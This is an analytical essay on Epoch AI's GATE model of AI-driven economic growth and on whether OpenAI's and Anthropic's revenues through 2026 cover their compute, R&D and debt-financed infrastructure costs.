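GATE assumes by default that AI can eventually do every task, given enough compute. Users can set a lower limit, and Epoch AI reports that the model behaves similarly up to that limit if it is high enough. The model also assumes that software can replace physical work without robots. This affects the investment result, because a planner who had to build robots for farms, mines and hospitals would get less from each extra chip. Benzell thought that full automation would require replacing most of the world's physical capital, and Fradkin compared the task to electrifying the world's cars, which is still far from finished. The model also leaves out training data, which might run short before compute does.

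The model has no companies or markets, and so no prices, wages or interest rates. It therefore can't show whether the companies that paid for the chips would get their money back. It also treats humanity as a single saver. Benzell objected that automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and that governments can change national saving by running deficits. He had advised Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate.

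Epoch thanked the economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for extensive reviews of the model. Economists are likely to question its use of a single, constant ρ. AI that makes an experienced lawyer more productive today may replace that lawyer in five years, so how much people and AI complement each other will change during the transition. Epoch's researchers accept in the *GATE* paper that these relationships are likely to be more complex and to change over time. Benzell added that one number has to cover every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. A few essential tasks could hold back growth even if most are easy to substitute, so he advised users to choose a more negative ρ than the default.

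Other omissions make GATE's estimates too conservative. Technology outside AI never improves in the model, so even an economy full of AI scientists discovers no new drugs or materials. Epoch AI left this progress out partly because it can make future consumption infinite, which the planner's calculation can't handle. Epoch AI also warns against relying on the model near or after full automation. Training stops at full automation because the model includes no tasks beyond those people can already do.

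Some AI researchers think GATE is far too conservative about AI improving AI. They expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms while running on much the same chips. Potlogea and Ho reply that software in GATE can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%. The model's assumptions therefore rule out such an explosion, so its results can't be evidence against one. The objection doesn't support spending $25 trillion either, since such software might need fewer new chips.

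Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from having critics on both sides, and argue for moderate confidence that AI will greatly accelerate growth. But the errors needn't cancel out, because better technology outside AI would mainly raise growth later, when AI can do a lot of research, whereas the lack of robots would reduce the return on chips the planner buys in 2025.

Potlogea and Ho mainly argue against confident scepticism among economists. They cite Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, or under 0.2% a year. GATE's default run adds ten times that ten-year total in 2027 alone. Potlogea and Ho say they took a standard growth model, added what researchers know about AI development, and usually found a large acceleration. That is a fair challenge to anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1%, their example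 of extreme scepticism. It is much less of a challenge to Acemoglu's estimate, which covers only ten years and is compatible with much faster growth later.

Economists haven't settled the question since. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a paper by Jones that contrasts explosive growth with growth limited by bottlenecks, and one by Davidson on the demanding conditions under which automated AI research would cause explosive growth.

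Epoch doesn't appear to have released a new version of GATE. In late November 2026, GATE's documentation still described the 2025 model and listed an analysis of which settings matter most as future work. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) called GATE the most complete model of its kind that Epoch knew of, but said it still had to be calibrated to real data and tuned to give realistic predictions. For 2026, Epoch planned a different interactive model that would extrapolate actual trends in AI companies' revenue and compute.

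## Have AI revenues grown fast enough to pay for the compute?

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI said investors might be persuaded to keep paying for larger training runs if, for example, a new model such as GPT-5 earned over $20 billion within a year of its release, or if AI learned to operate a computer and work independently in the background.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the company's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at $13 billion that month and over $40 billion a year later. If it grew steadily, OpenAI took in about $24 billion over the year, so the company as a whole passed the mark. GPT-5 alone almost certainly didn't, because OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.2 after four months, during which all the company's products together earned about $6 billion.

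You and Bye link the 2026 surge in revenue to coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision. They think these agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the time Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025.

### What GPT-5 earned and what it cost

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have suggested that each model earns back its own development costs, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, bigger one. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, checked this for GPT-5. (Epoch discloses that it has commercial relationships with both companies.)

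Only some of OpenAI's finances are public, and only for the company as a whole, so Epoch AI counted all of its revenue between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's monthly revenue first reached $1 billion in July 2025 and was about $1.7 billion by December. An average of about $1.5 billion a month gives $6.1 billion for the period.

The next step was the cost of running the models. OpenAI reportedly earned $13.1 billion in 2025 with a gross margin of 33%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, which here is nearly all inference. OpenAI must therefore have spent about $8.8 billion on inference that year. Sevilla and colleagues gave GPT-5's four months a share of this in proportion to revenue, and added $0.2 billion for other equipment:

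inference cost = 8.8 × (6.1 / 13.1) + 0.2 ≈ $4.3 billion

gross margin = (6.1 − 4.3) / 6.1 ≈ 30%

Software companies usually have gross margins of 60% to 80%. The 90% interval for GPT-5's margin is 25% to 45%. The method assumes that costs rise and fall with revenue, so the estimate had to be close to the reported 33% and can't be used to determine whether GPT-5 was cheaper to run than earlier models.

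When Epoch first published the study in January 2026, it put the gross margin at about 50%. In March it raised its estimate of inference costs, after getting new information and comments from people familiar with the matter. It also stopped counting compute for free users as a sales and marketing expense. That compute is a large cost, because only about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went on paying customers. If free use is treated as advertising, OpenAI kept about 66% of its revenue that year, which is normal for software, but its total compute bill is the same.

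Staff, marketing and administration used up the remaining $2 billion or so, leaving OpenAI close to breaking even before research and development. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an old agreement, which probably pushed it into a loss.

Research costs are harder to assign to one model, because some of the work behind GPT-5 also went into earlier and later models. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025, more than half of it on compute. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent between the release of its previous reasoning model, o3, in April and the launch of GPT-5 in August. That came to about $5 billion, against a gross profit of $2 billion during GPT-5's four months. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay its R&D, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Including GPT-5.2 up to early 2026 raises the gross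 profit to about $4 billion and the R&D cost to more than $7 billion.

So Altman and Amodei's account doesn't fit GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues still don't call the model a bad investment, since progress attracts customers and funding, and they note that Uber ran up a $32.5 billion deficit before its first profitable year. But unlike Uber, AI developers have to rebuild their product every few months, so their gross profit has to catch up with R&D spending that keeps rising. OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year, and Sevilla and colleagues assume that its R&D spending was growing 2.3-fold. With a constant 33% margin, gross profit would take nearly five years to catch up, and revenue would by then be above $2 trillion a year. OpenAI can hardly count on revenue that high, so it needs better margins, models that last longer, or slower growth in R&D spending.

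### Revenue and compute in 2026

Since then revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic accounted for most of the increase in 2026, as its run rate rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion. The combined total is somewhat inconsistent because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

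Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that quarter's revenue from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The second-quarter figures come from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. For 2025, Epoch AI relied on press reports of Anthropic's projections late that year.

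| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $17.1 billion | 131% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 151% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 58% |

In 2025 neither company earned enough to cover its compute. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about twice its spending on compute, including training. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

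Anthropic then lost $567 million in the third quarter. Its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, and it had to buy $5 billion of compute under short-term agreements, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

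OpenAI is in a weaker position. If its compute spending triples again in 2026, it will reach about $50 billion. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, but the rate had been that high for only two months, so revenue for the full year will be well below compute spending. The run rate was about 20% below the company's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). In October, OpenAI had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

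Two flat months don't establish a trend, especially as OpenAI's revenue had grown 50% from the second quarter to the third. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports both that growth and a third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion. OpenAI wouldn't tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. Anthropic's quarterly figures are more reliable because they come from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

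### Who is lending the money

A developer can pay for compute before it has the revenue if investors will lend against its future sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's experience that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt from investors for the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

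About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and it repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips to recover money, and Broadcom, which supplies them, has promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt covered by this promise and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that isn't covered. Part of the gap is because holders of the uncovered debt are repaid last. Another $15.2 billion is for building five data centres, and Google will cover some of the losses if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying rent.

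These deals show that the money was available, but lenders relied heavily on backing from Broadcom and Google. Only about 9% of the debt had no backing from a larger company. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing in the same way by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would take close to $700 billion, and it is far from clear that suppliers could back that much.

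Anthropic's obligations have since grown far beyond that first programme. By the end of September 2026 it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year, roughly equal to a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. About $378 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year. Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue to make those payments if compute still took 58% of revenue. That is three times its current revenue, an increase that looks modest beside its recent growth, though Anthropic says in its prospectus that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. It also can't easily cancel the commitments if demand disappoints.

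The largest technology companies are also running short of spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, forcing them to borrow or draw on savings. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that AI-related bonds from such companies would exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

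The Bank of England warned in November that AI's need for finance was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. It put the biggest cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). That figure includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as debt, so it isn't a forecast of losses. The Bank also called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it, so if its sales fell they could lose money in several ways at once.

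Epoch AI and the Bank can both be right, because easy lending today is part of what the Bank worries about. Epoch's conclusion is less secure for other developers. By December OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount and its target valuation. It reportedly has $130 billion and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, so it isn't about to run out of money. But investors became more cautious as soon as growth paused.

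### How much of the gain developers keep

Lenders get their money back only if developers keep enough of the value they create. Epoch's David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or 13-fold a year (summarised in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A developer that never improved its model would have to sell 13 times as much a year later to earn the same revenue. Its running costs would probably fall too, but competition would force it to pass most of the saving on to customers. Developers therefore need some of the spending that looks like investment in growth just to stay in business.

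So far developers have avoided the worst of this by selling better models. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, which is only 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. Six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which offer free downloadable models, together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the best downloadable models were just four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and four months is as long as GPT-5 lasted.

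Selling more doesn't automatically help AI companies cover their compute costs, because each new customer needs more compute, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. An ordinary software company, by contrast, can serve another customer for almost nothing.

### Average and marginal returns

Anthropic's two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute is an average return, but a decision to buy more compute depends on the marginal return, which is the revenue the next dollar would add. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose by a little over $4 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with only about $1.20 of extra revenue. This measure is crude because Anthropic was paying unusually high prices for compute, some of that compute went into training models that had not yet earned anything, and some of the new revenue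 would have come anyway as more businesses adopted existing models.

The return on larger training runs is even harder to isolate. Combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, yet the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, from 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It attributes the pause to the time needed to build data centres and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch's researchers expected pretraining to start growing again with GPT-6, which implies that GPT-5 did not use more of it than GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI tripled its revenue in GPT-5's first year largely by means other than increased pretraining.

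Inference improved at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do nearly twice as much of this work. Developers also turned their models into more useful products, especially coding agents. You and Bye separate technical progress from diffusion, the spread of existing technology to more users, and expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Some of this year's revenue therefore comes from training that developers paid for earlier.

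Epoch AI argued in 2025 that better algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers make use of more compute. If so, it would be wrong to credit algorithms with a gain that compute made possible. But an investor still needs to know how much profit a training run ten times as large would add if nothing else changed. To find out, a developer would have to train a large model and a small one with the same methods, sell both with the same products, and compare the profits. Company accounts don't contain that comparison, so even fast revenue growth can't show how much the extra compute added.

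Much of the return on a better model may be revenue that its developer takes from rivals. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's revenue stalled after early testers disliked GPT-6.2, while Google's latest model was gaining customers. Each developer has good reason to spend heavily to avoid falling behind, even if the extra training adds little to what customers spend on AI overall. An investor who owned shares in all of them would gain nothing when a customer switched from one to another.
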